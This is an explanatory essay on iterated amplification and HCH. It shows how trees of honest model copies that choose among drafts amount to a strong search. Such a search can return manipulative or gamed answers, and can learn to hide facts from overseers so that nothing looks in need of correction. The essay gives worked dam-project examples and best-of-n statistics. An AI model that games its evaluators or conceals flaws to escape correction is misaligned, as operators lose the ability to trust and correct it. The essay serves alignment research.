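# How a tree of honest copies can search its way to a manipulative answer

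## The tree of copies and why it was expected to stay honest

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems to answer questions that no single person could answer or check. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, developed it in the 2010s. The proposal centers on a tree of people, or of models that stand in for people, who can each hand parts of a question to further copies of themselves. Everyone in the tree means well, but whether that makes the answer at the top trustworthy is disputed.

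The proposal addresses a problem in training machine-learning systems, which need some signal of how well they are doing. A program can compute that signal for the game of Go, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks where neither works, such as making economic policy or designing a city's transit system. Developers could build the transit system and see how well it works, but each trial would take about ten years. A tempting alternative is to train on a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what people want. The paper's example is user satisfaction. A system trained hard enough to raise its ratings may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate its users into rating it highly.

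Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a summary of Christiano's scheme, describes the resulting tradeoff between ability and safety. Training a system to find its own way to a goal can make it more capable than humans, but in practice the goal is a proxy, and even a proxy that is almost right can have a disastrous optimum. Training it to imitate a human expert carries much less of this risk, but the system ends up only about as capable as the expert. Christiano wanted to build a system that surpasses the expert and keeps the safety of imitation.

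### One question in the tree

The idealised version of the tree is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a 2016 essay that he reposted in 2018. In his definition, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine at hand. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano offered this as the best precise definition he knew of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he granted that it had plenty of problems. Nobody can build HCH, but it is a target for systems that people can build.

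Suppose a city wants to know which of two transit designs is better, and each Hugh has one day to work. The Hugh at the top can't settle the question in a day, so he asks three smaller ones: which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. Each question goes to a fresh copy, and the time he spends waiting for answers doesn't count against his day. The copy with the cost question splits it into construction, maintenance, disruption to the city, and how to weigh spending now against spending later. The copy with the construction question asks another copy to find comparable projects and what they cost. This last Hugh can do that in a day, and he sends back a figure. Christiano and colleagues use this breakdown to illustrate their training method, and it fits HCH just as well.

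The answers then go back up the tree. The figure goes into an estimate of construction costs, and the estimate goes into a comparison of total costs. The top Hugh receives three short replies, for example that the first design serves more people, costs a fifth more, and depends on a tunnel through bad ground. He makes a value judgement about whether the extra passengers are worth the money and the risk, though neither he nor any other copy has looked at all the evidence. Copies further down have already made smaller value judgements on his behalf.

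The questions have to get smaller on the way down. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's essay, explained that if every copy passed his question on unchanged, nobody would do any work. Without some such rule, the definition also doesn't single out one answer. Another commenter, cousin_it, imagined an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer, and a tree full of that answer satisfies the definition. Christiano agreed that the definition can have several solutions, and said that if one of them is bad, somebody has to rule it out. A tree of fixed depth removes this ambiguity, because the copies at the bottom have nobody left to ask.

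In the same discussion, cousin_it proposed a tree with ten levels, in which each person thinks for a day and makes ten queries. That comes to 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹, or about 1.1 billion copies and some three million years of work. Christiano guessed that such a tree might get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if copies could also pass around pointers to each other's work, but he added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus. No single Hugh would therefore know much about physics, even if the tree as a whole reached general relativity.

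### Training a model to stand in for the tree

Amplification means combining many copies of an agent into a system more capable than one copy. Christiano and colleagues write H for the human, X for the current model and Amplify^H(X) for the two working together. H receives a question, asks X a fixed number of subquestions, reading each answer before asking the next, and then writes a final answer. Even if the division of labour is inefficient and ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from the combination. In Cotra's example, a personal assistant might have one copy of the model schedule the client's meetings, another order lunch and another balance the client's budget, and then put the results together.

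Distillation means training a faster model to reproduce what the amplified system does. The amplified system is slow and expensive, because every answer takes many calls. The new model learns to give the same answer straight off, without the asking around. This part is no longer speculative: Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* describes developers today cheaply recovering most or all of a model's performance by training an initially weaker model to imitate its outputs. In Christiano's scheme the new model then takes the old one's place as H's helper, and the cycle begins again. If A[t] is the model after round t, then

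A[t+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[t])).

A commenter under Cotra's summary worked through the case where the first model is useless and H consults two copies per round. After n rounds, the model imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. With ten copies per round, the group has (10ⁿ − 1)/9 people, so ten rounds give the same 1.1 billion as cousin_it's tree. Nobody has to run the tree, because if all goes well, one model learns to answer roughly as the whole tree would have.

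Cotra compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its neural network suggests moves, a tree search uses the network many times to find better moves than it would pick alone, and the network is then trained to predict the search's results. The search corresponds to amplification and the training to distillation. In Go, the rules determine who won, but Christiano and colleagues stress that iterated amplification has no such outside score, and that what counts as a good answer is implicit in how H asks questions and combines the replies.

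They tried the loop on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written routine in H's place. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, and it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the routine per problem. This is decent evidence that the loop can run stably. It has no bearing on honesty, because a routine that splits up graph problems has no opinions to flatter and no operator to mislead.

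### What has to survive each round

"Alignment" has a narrow meaning in this debate. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano defined intent alignment as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". An AI can meet this definition and still fail at the task. For example, an assistant who misreads your calendar and buys a ticket for the wrong day is still aligned. He would not be aligned if he bought the right ticket to win your trust so that he could later misuse the company card.

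The argument for the scheme has the form of a proof by induction, but no one has proved the steps. It starts with an aligned model and, according to Cotra, then requires two things. Distillation must produce a model that behaves as its teacher would have, without losing important parts of what the teacher values. Amplification needs a way to call an aligned agent many times without introducing optimisation towards something the operator does not want. Both conditions must hold in every round, because the model produced in one round helps to supervise the next. If a model had a slight habit of telling its overseer what the overseer likes to hear, it would pass the habit on through the training data, and its successor would then help to produce the data for the model after that. If each round carried an independent 1% chance of permanently losing alignment, the chance of losing it within a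 hundred rounds would be about 63%.

### Choosing among answers

People often do good work by producing several answers and keeping one, and a copy in the tree can do the same. A *candidate* is one of the answers a copy chooses from. An *evaluator* is whatever scores or ranks the candidates, such as a copy, a person, a trained model or an automatic test. *Best-of-n* means drawing n candidates and keeping the one the evaluator scores highest, as when someone takes thirty photographs of herself and uses the one her sister likes best.

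The highest score can go to a bad answer. A *manipulative answer* wins by its effect on the evaluator's judgement rather than by being right. Suppose a worried patient asks ten doctors and goes with the one who reassures him most. He may well end up with the wrong diagnosis because he chose by reassurance, although all ten doctors told him what they believed and none manipulated him in the ordinary sense.

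A *gamed answer* scores well by exploiting a fault in the test or the scoring rule. Researchers also call this reward hacking. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, gives an example in which every helper is trying to be useful. An operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of helpers suggests increasing the number of views, and a second group, which does not know what the views are for, raises the number by counting each view three times.

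### The hope

The strongest form of the hope is that if a copy would not mislead the operator, a system built by consulting that copy many times would not either.

There are good reasons to expect the tree to stay honest. A trusted person, or a faithful imitation of one, decides everything that happens in it. Cotra bases the hope on each copy continuing to act, in every decision, as a human assistant would. The tree could tell a deliberate lie only if some copy wrote it, and by assumption none would. Human organisations staffed by decent people do go wrong, often through rivalry and office politics, but Christiano and colleagues observe that copies trained only to solve the problem in front of them have no conflicting interests to manage.

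Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) responds to the worry about a hundred rounds. A corrigible agent cooperates with its operator by keeping him informed, helping him find out whether he built the right thing, and letting him correct it. Christiano thinks this is easy to learn, since an agent needs only a rough understanding of people to predict that they don't want their machines to lie to them. He also thinks corrigibility repairs itself. An agent with a slightly wrong picture of what its operator wants still knows that he would like the picture to improve, so it will help improve it and build successors that do the same. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, because a small misstep leads back to the path. If he is right, the 1% in the calculation above is the wrong model, because small losses of alignment would shrink from round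 to round, and only an error large enough to destroy corrigibility itself would do lasting damage. Christiano therefore proposed corrigibility as the property to preserve through the induction.

Many people have lost faith in the training scheme, but the idea survives. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) rejects iterated amplification as a route to very powerful AI, yet tries to preserve the intuition that a system might refrain from lying because its supervisors would not want it to. The post builds on the researcher Abram Demski's distinction between a system that maximises the rating a person will give later and one whose plans the person rates before it acts. The first system has a reason to deceive or brainwash the person. With the second, the person would give a plan to brainwash him a low rating, which is an improvement as long as he can tell what the plan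 is.

Christiano was less certain than the strong form suggests. In the HCH essay he saw a tension between capability and faithfulness, because a more guarded human makes the system less capable, and he did not know whether a prudent human could have both. He guessed that one buildable variant, max-HCH, which outputs whatever maximises the evaluation of a human who can consult max-HCH, could probably match the abilities of the underlying learning algorithm. He thought a variant that only predicts what the human would say probably could not. The variant he thought more capable therefore has an evaluator and a search for high scores in its definition. The FAQ raises the question of why anyone should trust an aggregate of aligned agents, which some critics refuse to do, and it describes whether amplification preserves alignment as an open question.

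The argument that the tree will stay honest is based on a copy who answers a question by thinking about it and asking for help with the parts. A conscientious copy with a thousand helpers might instead ask each of them for a complete proposal, compare the proposals as fairly as he can, and send the best one up the tree. This raises the question of whether the tree stays honest when the copies' honest work includes choosing among very many candidates.

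## How honest local choices add up to one large search

A copy who asks ten helpers for complete proposals and forwards the best one has run a small search. His helpers can do the same with the parts of their proposals, and so can their helpers. Together, these small searches form a larger one that no copy has to plan and none sees in full.

Suppose a ministry wants to dam a river and must choose between a concrete dam in a gorge and a cheaper earth embankment further downstream. Water spilling over the top can wash away an earth embankment but usually not a concrete dam, so the choice depends heavily on how large a flood the river can produce. The ministry asks the tree for a two-page recommendation. Each copy follows an instruction from *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a non-profit lab that studied how to split reasoning among many people: "Return what is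 most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." The top copy therefore answers to the ministry, and every other copy answers to the copy who asked him.

### The recommendation, level by level

The top copy intends to give the ministry reliable advice. He could write the two pages himself, but he knows his first attempt is rarely his best, so he asks ten copies to each write a complete draft. He reads all ten and sends one to the ministry.

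Each drafter intends to be accurate and easy to follow. Each draft needs three sections, on floods, costs and the villages that the reservoir would submerge. For each section, the drafter asks five copies for a version and keeps the best one. The drafter then puts the three chosen sections together and sends the combined draft up the tree.

A copy asked to write a flood section has to say how large a flood the dam should withstand. He wants the right number and knows that different methods give different numbers, so he asks five copies to each give an estimate and explain it. He builds his section around the estimate with the most convincing explanation and drops the other four.

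At the bottom of the tree, a copy gets the river records and a day to work on them. He intends to report what the data support. He may throw out a few readings that look like instrument faults, and he sends a figure and a page of explanation to the copy above him.

If the cost and village sections work the same way, the tree has 1 + 10 + 150 + 750 = 911 copies. Although no copy compared more than ten versions of anything, the final document uses only one of ten drafts, three of 150 sections and three of 750 estimates, and leaves out the work of 903 copies.

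The copies choose among answers because doing so weeds out arithmetic slips and drafts that leave out a village. But suppose the last thirty years of river records are tidy and the older ones are patchy. A copy who uses only the recent records gets a smooth curve, a short explanation and a low flood estimate. A copy who includes the older ones gets a higher estimate, a wide range and a page of caveats. The section writer receives five explanations and picks the clean one, because in his experience a clear explanation is a sign of good work. The low estimate makes the embankment look safe, so his section reaches a definite conclusion. The drafter likes definite conclusions, so he prefers this section to one whose writer admits that the records can't settle the matter. The top copy then receives ten drafts, and the clearest of them recommends the embankment without reservation.

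One copy working alone would probably have written a more hedged answer, and the ministry would have known to worry about floods. Instead, the ministry gets confident advice to build a dam that a large flood could destroy. The winning draft is manipulative, although nobody tried to mislead anyone. This outcome depends on the assumption that tidy explanations and low estimates happen to go together. If the tidiest explanation had come from the full record, the same process would have improved the advice.

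### Several drafts, one winner

Best-of-n is the plainest way for a search to enter the tree. William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, writes it as an optimisation problem. There is a question Y, a set D of possible answers and an amplified overseer M₂, meaning an overseer who can call on helpers. The goal is the answer in D that the overseer rates highest:

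X* = argmax over X in D of M₂("How good is answer X to Y?").

For the ministry's question, D is the ten drafts, and M₂ is the top copy with whatever help he gets in judging them. Better help improves his standard, but the tree still searches for whatever he rates highest with that help. D can also be far larger, since a developer can let it be everything a model might write and search it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards answers that the overseer rates highly.

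HCH only imitates Hugh and maximises nothing, but this gives less protection than it seems to. If the real Hugh would ask for ten drafts and keep the best, a perfect imitation of him will too.

### Revising until the reviewer approves

A drafter may prefer to write one version and improve it. He sends it to a reviewing copy, deals with the objections and resubmits it until there are none left. If the eighth version passes, the reviewer has rejected seven, much as it would in a contest among eight drafts. But the drafter wrote each new version knowing what was wrong with the last, so revision can get further than a contest with the same number of drafts, either towards a better report or towards one that the reviewer merely can't fault.

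Suppose the reviewer objects that the flood figure depends on only thirty years of measurements. The drafter could look for older records, or he could write that the figure uses "the complete modern record", which is true and which he may honestly think is a fairer description. Either change can satisfy the reviewer. The process stops at the first version in which the reviewer sees no fault, whether the faults are gone or have just become hard to see. An honest drafter never tries to hide anything, but over many rounds he makes many small changes of wording, and he has no reason to revisit the ones that happen to stop the objections.

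Fresh reviewers make this search easier. In the basic tree, each question goes to a new copy with no memory of earlier versions, and a drafter who sincerely believes a reviewer was mistaken can ask another one. Suppose one in five reviewers would approve a certain flawed draft. If the drafter asks five reviewers independently, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about two in three.

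### Asking what the user wants, and then what is best

Christiano identifies two ways a group can become incorrigible while each member is still trying to cooperate. One starts with a division of labour that seems sensible. A copy asks one helper, "What does the user want?" and gets a description of the user's values. He then asks another helper, "What behaviour is best according to those values?" and follows the reply.

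In the dam case, the first helper reads the ministry's statements and reports that it wants cheap electricity, few people displaced and a low risk of flooding. The second helper compares plans against this list. One plan scores well by having the ministry sign the construction contracts before parliament reviews the project in the spring, because a delay would make the electricity more expensive. Signing early also takes away the ministry's chance to change its mind. The first helper didn't list keeping that chance as one of the ministry's wishes, because nobody thinks of it as a feature of a dam. He described the ministry's wishes as well as he could, and the second helper answered the question he was asked.

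In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a 2018 post by Wei Dai, a regular critic of the scheme, readers pressed Christiano on what was wrong with this division. One reader suggested that the problem arises when the second helper has a better model of the user than the first. The system would then be maximising an approximation of the user's values. It could work out that the user would correct it on learning this, which would lower its score, so it would have a reason to hide the fact. Christiano thought the problem was broader, and that asking what is best according to a list of values would never be robustly corrigible, even with a very good model of the user and very mild optimisation, because it is the wrong question.

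Christiano would have the copy ask what he should do, given that V is his best guess about the user's values. The answer can differ from the answer to how to maximise V, because a copy who treats V as a guess has a reason to go back to the ministry and check, while one who simply maximises V has no use for more information about what the user wants. Wei Dai had assumed that any sensible description of the ministry's values would include some uncertainty, and asked why that wasn't enough. Christiano replied that the copy also has to know that V is meant to be the user's values, since otherwise he can't tell what would count as information about V.

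The same point applies to very small jobs. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano says a copy should never ask for the fastest way to make the user some toast. It should ask for the fastest corrigible way, or for a method with its pros and cons, which the helper should work out while devising the method. In the dam example, a helper given that request would have to note beside the early signing date that the ministry could no longer back out cheaply. Christiano also expects that if a copy reasons backwards from a goal and finds that the next step is to stop a meddlesome human from interfering, it will notice that this step is bad.

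Not every harmful result is incorrigible in Christiano's sense. Wei Dai gave the example of an AI that is told to make money and hacks into a bank undetectably, not knowing that its user would think this wrong. Christiano called this a failure of competence. The hack would have been incorrigible if the AI had avoided detection because it expected the user to correct it. By this standard, the low flood estimate in the dam example is a failure of competence by the copy who made it. The result is harder to classify one level up, where a version of the report can be chosen because it gives the reader nothing to correct.

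Christiano accepted that the copies' good intentions may not carry over to the tree. "A giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned," he wrote in the discussion, and he said the same of a single aligned person who carries out a long computation. He thought it looked feasible to keep every piece of optimisation in the tree corrigible, but he wasn't sure, and he said he didn't know exactly what the person in the tree should do to achieve it.

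### Arguments that convince and therefore spread

Christiano's other source of incorrigibility in groups can arise when copies send each other arguments, warnings and ways of working, and each copy decides what is worth repeating. It doesn't require anyone to ask a bad question, or even to ask for more than one draft.

Suppose a copy near the bottom finds an old report of a landslide in the gorge and adds a note that the concrete dam may be unsafe. The copy above him finds this alarming and moves it to the top of his section, and the drafter above him does the same. Another copy finds that the clay for the embankment comes from a quarry of uneven quality. This may matter just as much, but it is dull to read, and the copy above him leaves it out for lack of space. The 911 copies turn up hundreds of such facts, and the two pages have room for perhaps a dozen, so the ministry reads only the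 ones that copies at every level felt like passing on.

Passing on convincing arguments often works well, since correct proofs spread this way too. It goes wrong when an argument is convincing for a reason other than being correct, such as its urgency or its agreement with what the reader already believed. The more arguments a tree produces, the more likely it is that one of them happens to be extremely good at getting readers to repeat it. Because the readers are all copies of one person, an argument that fools one of them will probably fool most of the others.

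Christiano was concerned about more than arguments. He thought that the patterns that spread through a group might come to work towards goals the operator doesn't share. Such a pattern could be a set of instructions to split questions in a certain way, keep notes in a certain form, and give the same instructions to one's own helpers. Copies who find the method useful will follow it and hand it on. Ought points out that a tree in which copies can call further copies and pass around pointers to stored information is computationally universal, meaning it can run any program an ordinary computer can. The copies could simulate a universal Turing machine, a very simple general-purpose computer, with each copy responsible for a single step. A tree could therefore run a program that pursues some goal while each copy saw only one harmless-looking step. This doesn't show how likely such a program is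 to turn up among people trying to write a report on dams.

Of the two sources, Christiano was less worried about patterns that spread. He thought techniques for making a group harder to corrupt would probably deal with them, although the analysis was still confusing. For the question about what is best by the user's values, he saw no substitute for copies who understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous and avoid them. He could imagine a sufficiently paranoid person managing this today, but he mainly hoped for better theory.

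### The conditions for a search

This kind of search requires that the candidates differ, that the copies rank them by a shared standard, and that the copies pass the winners up the tree so later choices build on them. Biologists describe natural selection similarly, as variation, differences in success, and inheritance.

Taking away any of these conditions weakens the search. If the ten drafts were identical, choosing among them would change nothing. If every copy chose at random, the tree would discard just as much work, but its answer would be much like that of a tree that had asked for one version of everything. If the top copy read the ten drafts, set them aside and wrote his own from the river records, no draft would win, though he might remember a persuasive phrase.

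A tree of copies is unusually likely to have the shared standard, because Hugh's copies all like what Hugh likes. In an ordinary ministry, the engineer, the accountant and the lawyer each dislike different things, so a report that charms one may irritate another. If Hugh has a weakness for tidy explanations, it affects the section writer's choice of flood estimate, the drafter's choice of section and the top copy's choice of draft. None of these conditions depends on what the copies intend, so a group of honest people can meet them all, although their honesty does affect which candidates they write and what they try to reward.

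Distillation also carries the results of this selection into later models. If developers train the next model on the winning drafts, it will tend to write similar drafts on its first attempt, and the ten candidates in the following round will start from there. The losing drafts leave little trace, so someone who examined the new model would see it give one answer to one question, with no sign of the selection that shaped it.

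### Many copies, few rejected answers

A large tree doesn't have to search much. Suppose the top copy is asked whether a 10,000-line proof is valid. He gives each line to a separate copy, along with the earlier lines it cites, and asks whether it follows. If all 10,000 copies say yes, he reports that the proof is valid. No copy chooses among rival answers, so this tree has 10,001 copies and no rejected candidates. By contrast, a copy who asks ten others for a draft each and keeps one rejects nine candidates in a tree of only eleven copies.

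Basic amplification is closer to the proof than to the drafts. In the transit example from Christiano and colleagues, the construction cost goes into the total whether or not anyone likes the explanation given for it. If a copy makes an error, it affects the result, but the tree doesn't select for errors of a particular kind.

The same checkers can become part of a search if someone uses them differently. Suppose a mathematician has 5,000 attempted proofs of one theorem, each with a single bad line, and each checker misses a bad line one time in a thousand. On average, five of the proofs will pass. If he announces the first one that does, he will announce a flawed proof, even though the checkers are as careful as before. The number of copies and the hours they worked aren't enough to show how much a tree searches. That also depends on how many alternatives the copies compared and dropped,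 and by what standard.

### Systems built this way

Developers have already built systems with this structure. Google's AI co-scientist, which Gottweis, Weng, Daryin and colleagues presented in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), takes a research goal from a scientist and returns ranked hypotheses. It runs instances of Google's Gemini 2.0 model under different instructions. Some propose hypotheses, some review them, and some compare them in pairs, partly by simulating a debate between scientists. The results of these comparisons set an Elo rating for each hypothesis, as in chess. Other instances rework or combine highly rated hypotheses and enter the new versions in the same comparisons. One instance also summarises recurring criticisms, and the system gives this summary to the others in later rounds.

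The co-scientist keeps the best of many drafts, revises them after review and spreads successful ideas from one instance to the next. Its instances also share a standard, because the same underlying model writes and judges the hypotheses. Unlike Christiano's tree, it has fixed roles. A person evaluates its output at the end. Gottweis and colleagues had scientists test some of the proposals in the laboratory, including candidate drugs for a form of leukaemia, so the evaluation of those proposals did not rest on the model's ranking alone.

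*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that searches for better computer programs. Gemini models suggest changes to a program, and an automatic test runs and scores each new version. The system stores high-scoring versions in a database and shows the models examples from it when asking for the next changes. The judge is mainly code, which arguments can't persuade, but a program can still exploit a flaw in how the code calculates scores.

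## How strongly the tree selects and what a flawed evaluator lets through

Whether a search finds a flaw in its evaluator depends mostly on how many candidates it compares and how rare the candidates that exploit the flaw are. The number of candidates competing in a tree is easy to underestimate because each copy reads only a few of them.

### Eight levels of choosing

Suppose a copy asks ten helpers for a complete answer and returns the best one. Each helper gets its answer the same way from ten helpers of its own, and this goes on for eight levels. The 10⁸ (100 million) copies at the bottom write all the answers, and the 11,111,111 copies above them only choose among those answers.

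If all the copies rank answers the same way, the tree returns the answer ranked highest among all 100 million. That answer outranks every other, so it beats the nine others in its first contest and wins every later contest too.

Each answer has a rank between 0 and 1, equal to the share of possible answers that the copies like no better. A random answer has probability u of ranking at or below u. The best of ten ranks that low only if all ten do, which has probability u¹⁰. At the second level the probability is (u¹⁰)¹⁰ = u¹⁰⁰, and after eight levels it is u raised to the power 10⁸. The result is the same for one reader who compares 100 million drafts, which would take about 190 years of nonstop reading at a draft a minute.

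The tree in the dam example was smaller and less regular, with 10 × 5 × 5 = 250 competing flood estimates, of which one was selected. Selection for tidy flood estimates was stronger than a single choice among five, but weaker than picking the tidiest of 250, because the top copy also considered costs and villages.

Real copies don't rank answers identically, because one is tired and another has just read something that makes him suspicious. Suppose that half of all choices follow the shared ranking and the other half are random. Take a rare kind of answer that would win any contest under the shared ranking. A choice that follows the ranking makes this kind about ten times as common among the winners as it was among the candidates, while a random choice leaves it as common as before. On average, each level multiplies its frequency by 5.5 instead of 10, so eight levels multiply it by 5.5⁸,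 or about 840,000. That is still very strong selection, though more than a hundred times weaker than the 10⁸ it would be without the noise.

The same question arises with genetic algorithms, which improve candidate solutions through repeated contests among them. *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* (Miller and Goldberg) models these contests and finds that selection pressure grows with the number of competitors.

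If one copy overrates a mediocre answer because of independent noise, a different copy judges that answer at the next level and would have to overrate it too for it to win again. An answer that appeals to a weakness of Hugh's can keep winning because every copy has that weakness. Many levels of choosing therefore remove most of the mistakes peculiar to individual copies and keep the ones they share.

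### Nats and bits

To compare different ways of selecting, researchers usually measure how far each one moves the answers away from what an unselected copy would say. Let Q(x) be the probability that an unselected copy gives answer x, and P(x) the probability that x comes out after selection. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all answers. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the factor by which selection has made x more likely, and D is the average logarithm of that factor over the answers that come out. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. Throwing away the worse half of all possible answers and picking at random from the rest costs one bit.

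For best-of-n the standard formula is

D = ln n − (n−1)/n.

Selection makes an answer of rank u more likely by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹, whose logarithm is ln n + (n−1) ln u. The average of ln u over the winners is −1/n, which gives the formula for D. The first term is what D would be if every winner ranked at the very top, and the second corrects for most winners ranking slightly lower.

The divergence is about 1.4 nats (2 bits) for n = 10 and about 17.4 nats (25 bits) for n = 10⁸. The number of candidates grows ten-million-fold while the divergence grows only about twelvefold, so an enormous search can produce a divergence that looks modest.

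*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is only an upper bound, although earlier papers had treated it as exact. It is exact in the idealised case where no two candidates are ever the same. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. Best-of-n can at most make the model always give the preferred answer, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, even when n is 10⁸ and the formula gives 17.4. In the paper's tests with a real language model, the formula already overestimated the divergence at about twenty samples for the question "What is the capital of France?"

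If δ is the probability of the single most likely answer, the formula is nearly exact when n²δ is much smaller than 1. With n = 10⁸, this requires δ to be far below 10⁻¹⁶. A two-page report easily satisfies this. If each of its 800 words could equally well have been either of two words, any particular report would have a probability of about 10⁻²⁴¹. For a yes-or-no answer, δ is at least 1/2. Short answers therefore limit how far the tree can move away from an ordinary copy, but long documents hardly do.

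Beirami and colleagues also show that the evaluator prefers the winner to a fresh, unselected answer at most n/(n+1) of the time. Best-of-n nearly reaches this bound when answers rarely repeat, so the rate for best-of-ten is about 91%. After eight levels, the copies would prefer a fresh draft to the tree's answer only about once in 100 million comparisons. The ministry can't judge from this whether the answer is right, because the tree selected it for the copies' preference.

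The number of drafts also doesn't fully determine how strongly a search selects. A copy might request drafts until one meets his standard, instead of choosing among a fixed number. If a share w of drafts meets it, he needs 1/w drafts on average, and Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence is ln(1/w). With w = 1/10, he reads ten drafts on average, as in best-of-ten, but the divergence is 2.3 nats instead of 1.4.

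Choosing parts separately also strengthens the search. A copy who picks the best of five complete drafts, each with three sections, has moved 0.8 nats. If he instead picks the best of five versions of each section, his helpers still write fifteen sections, but he has moved 2.4 nats, because the divergences of independent parts add up. The drafters in the dam example chose parts separately.

### Rare answers that fool every copy

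The simplest flaw in an evaluator is a blind spot. Suppose a fraction p of honest drafts happen to contain something, such as a very persuasive but wrong argument, that makes every copy prefer them to any sound answer.

A single draft is free of the exploit with probability 1 − p, and N independent drafts are all free of it with probability (1−p)^N. If even one draft contains it, that draft wins every contest on its way up. The tree therefore returns an exploit with probability

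1 − (1−p)^N.

The table gives this probability for p = one in a million, with the divergence for the same number of candidates.

| Candidates N | Levels of choosing among ten | Divergence | Chance that the tree returns an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.4 nats (2.0 bits) | 0.001% |
| 10⁴ | 4 | 8.2 nats (11.8 bits) | 1% |
| 10⁶ | 6 | 12.8 nats (18.5 bits) | 63% |
| 10⁷ | 7 | 15.1 nats (21.8 bits) | over 99.99% |

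As long as N is much smaller than 1/p, the chance of an exploit is close to N × p, so each level of choosing makes an exploit about ten times as likely. Exploits then go from rare to nearly certain within two or three levels. Someone who had used trees of up to four levels would have seen them fail on about one question in a hundred, and might reasonably think three more levels would be fine.

If a fraction p of unselected drafts contain some kind of answer, the chance that best-of-N selects one is at most N × p, whatever the kind of answer or the evaluator. Quantilizers, a method for limiting a search, build on this property. So if honest copies never write a certain manipulative answer, choosing among their drafts will never produce it. The drafters' honesty also helps when exploits are possible, because people who aren't trying to fool anyone presumably write fewer of them than people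 who are. Each level of choosing can then reduce that advantage by up to a factor of ten.

To keep the chance of an exploit below 1% in a tree with eight levels, p has to be below about one in ten billion. This would be very hard to check by reading drafts. If reviewers read a million random drafts and found no exploit, they could be 95% confident only that p is below three in a million. If p were that high, a tree with eight levels would almost certainly return an exploit. Reviewers who share the copies' blind spot would also fail to recognise an exploit when they read one.

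An example from Beirami and colleagues shows that there may be little warning before the search finds a rare answer. Their model has five possible answers, and the one the evaluator scores highest has a probability of one in 10,000. As n grows, the divergence levels off early, as if selection had reached its full effect. It rises again at around 10,000 samples, when the search starts to find the rare answer.

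The assumption that an exploit beats every sound answer is strong. If an exploit beats only most of them, a very good sound answer can still win. In a large tree, the winner then depends on whether the highest scores come from good answers or from large evaluator errors.

### Errors of degree

Most errors of judgement are small. A copy rates one draft a bit too high because it is well written and another a bit too low because its tables bored him. Write

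S = V + E,

where S is the score the evaluator gives, V is the true value of the answer and E is the evaluator's error.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. Picking the highest estimate favours options whose errors happen to be positive. In their simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

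Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the person picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. When they are three standard deviations apart, he picks it 98% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. Their original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at one standard deviation because of an error in their simulation.

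As a result, an honest copy who picks the best of ten drafts and tells the copy above him exactly how good he thinks it is will, on average, overstate its quality. This happens even if he is careful and his ratings of all ten drafts are right on average, because he reports only the winner's rating.

An overrated winner can still be a good answer. Let V and E be independent and normal, with standard deviations σ_V and σ_E, and let m_N be the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists values of m_N, such as 1.54 for N = 10 and 2.51 for N = 100. For N = 10⁸ it is about 5.7. Measured from the average draft, the winner's expected value is

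m_N · σ_V² / √(σ_V² + σ_E²).

If value and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's value averages 1.1 above the mean for N = 10, 1.8 for N = 100 and 4.0 for N = 10⁸. In each case, its score averages twice as far above the mean. The ministry gets a far better report than one copy would have written, but the improvement is only half as large as it looks.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) states the general result that selecting for high scores raises value and noise in proportion to their variances. If independent normal noise were an evaluator's only fault, choosing among more candidates would always help. But in the paper's measurements, true quality eventually fell as selection increased, so its evaluators must have had some other fault.

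A careful copy can correct for the curse by discounting scores. If values and errors are normally distributed, the best estimate of V given the score is S·σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_E²), with V and S measured from the average. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction of this kind, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a similar paper from a year later that used the same approach. The discount makes the copy's expectations more realistic, but it changes his choice only if some candidates are harder to judge than others. Suppose σ_V is 1, one draft scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 2, and another scores 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5. Their expected values are 0.6 and 1.6, so the copy should prefer the draft with the lower score. To apply the discount, he needs to know how large his errors are, which is difficult if he has a blind spot.

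### When the best scores are mostly error

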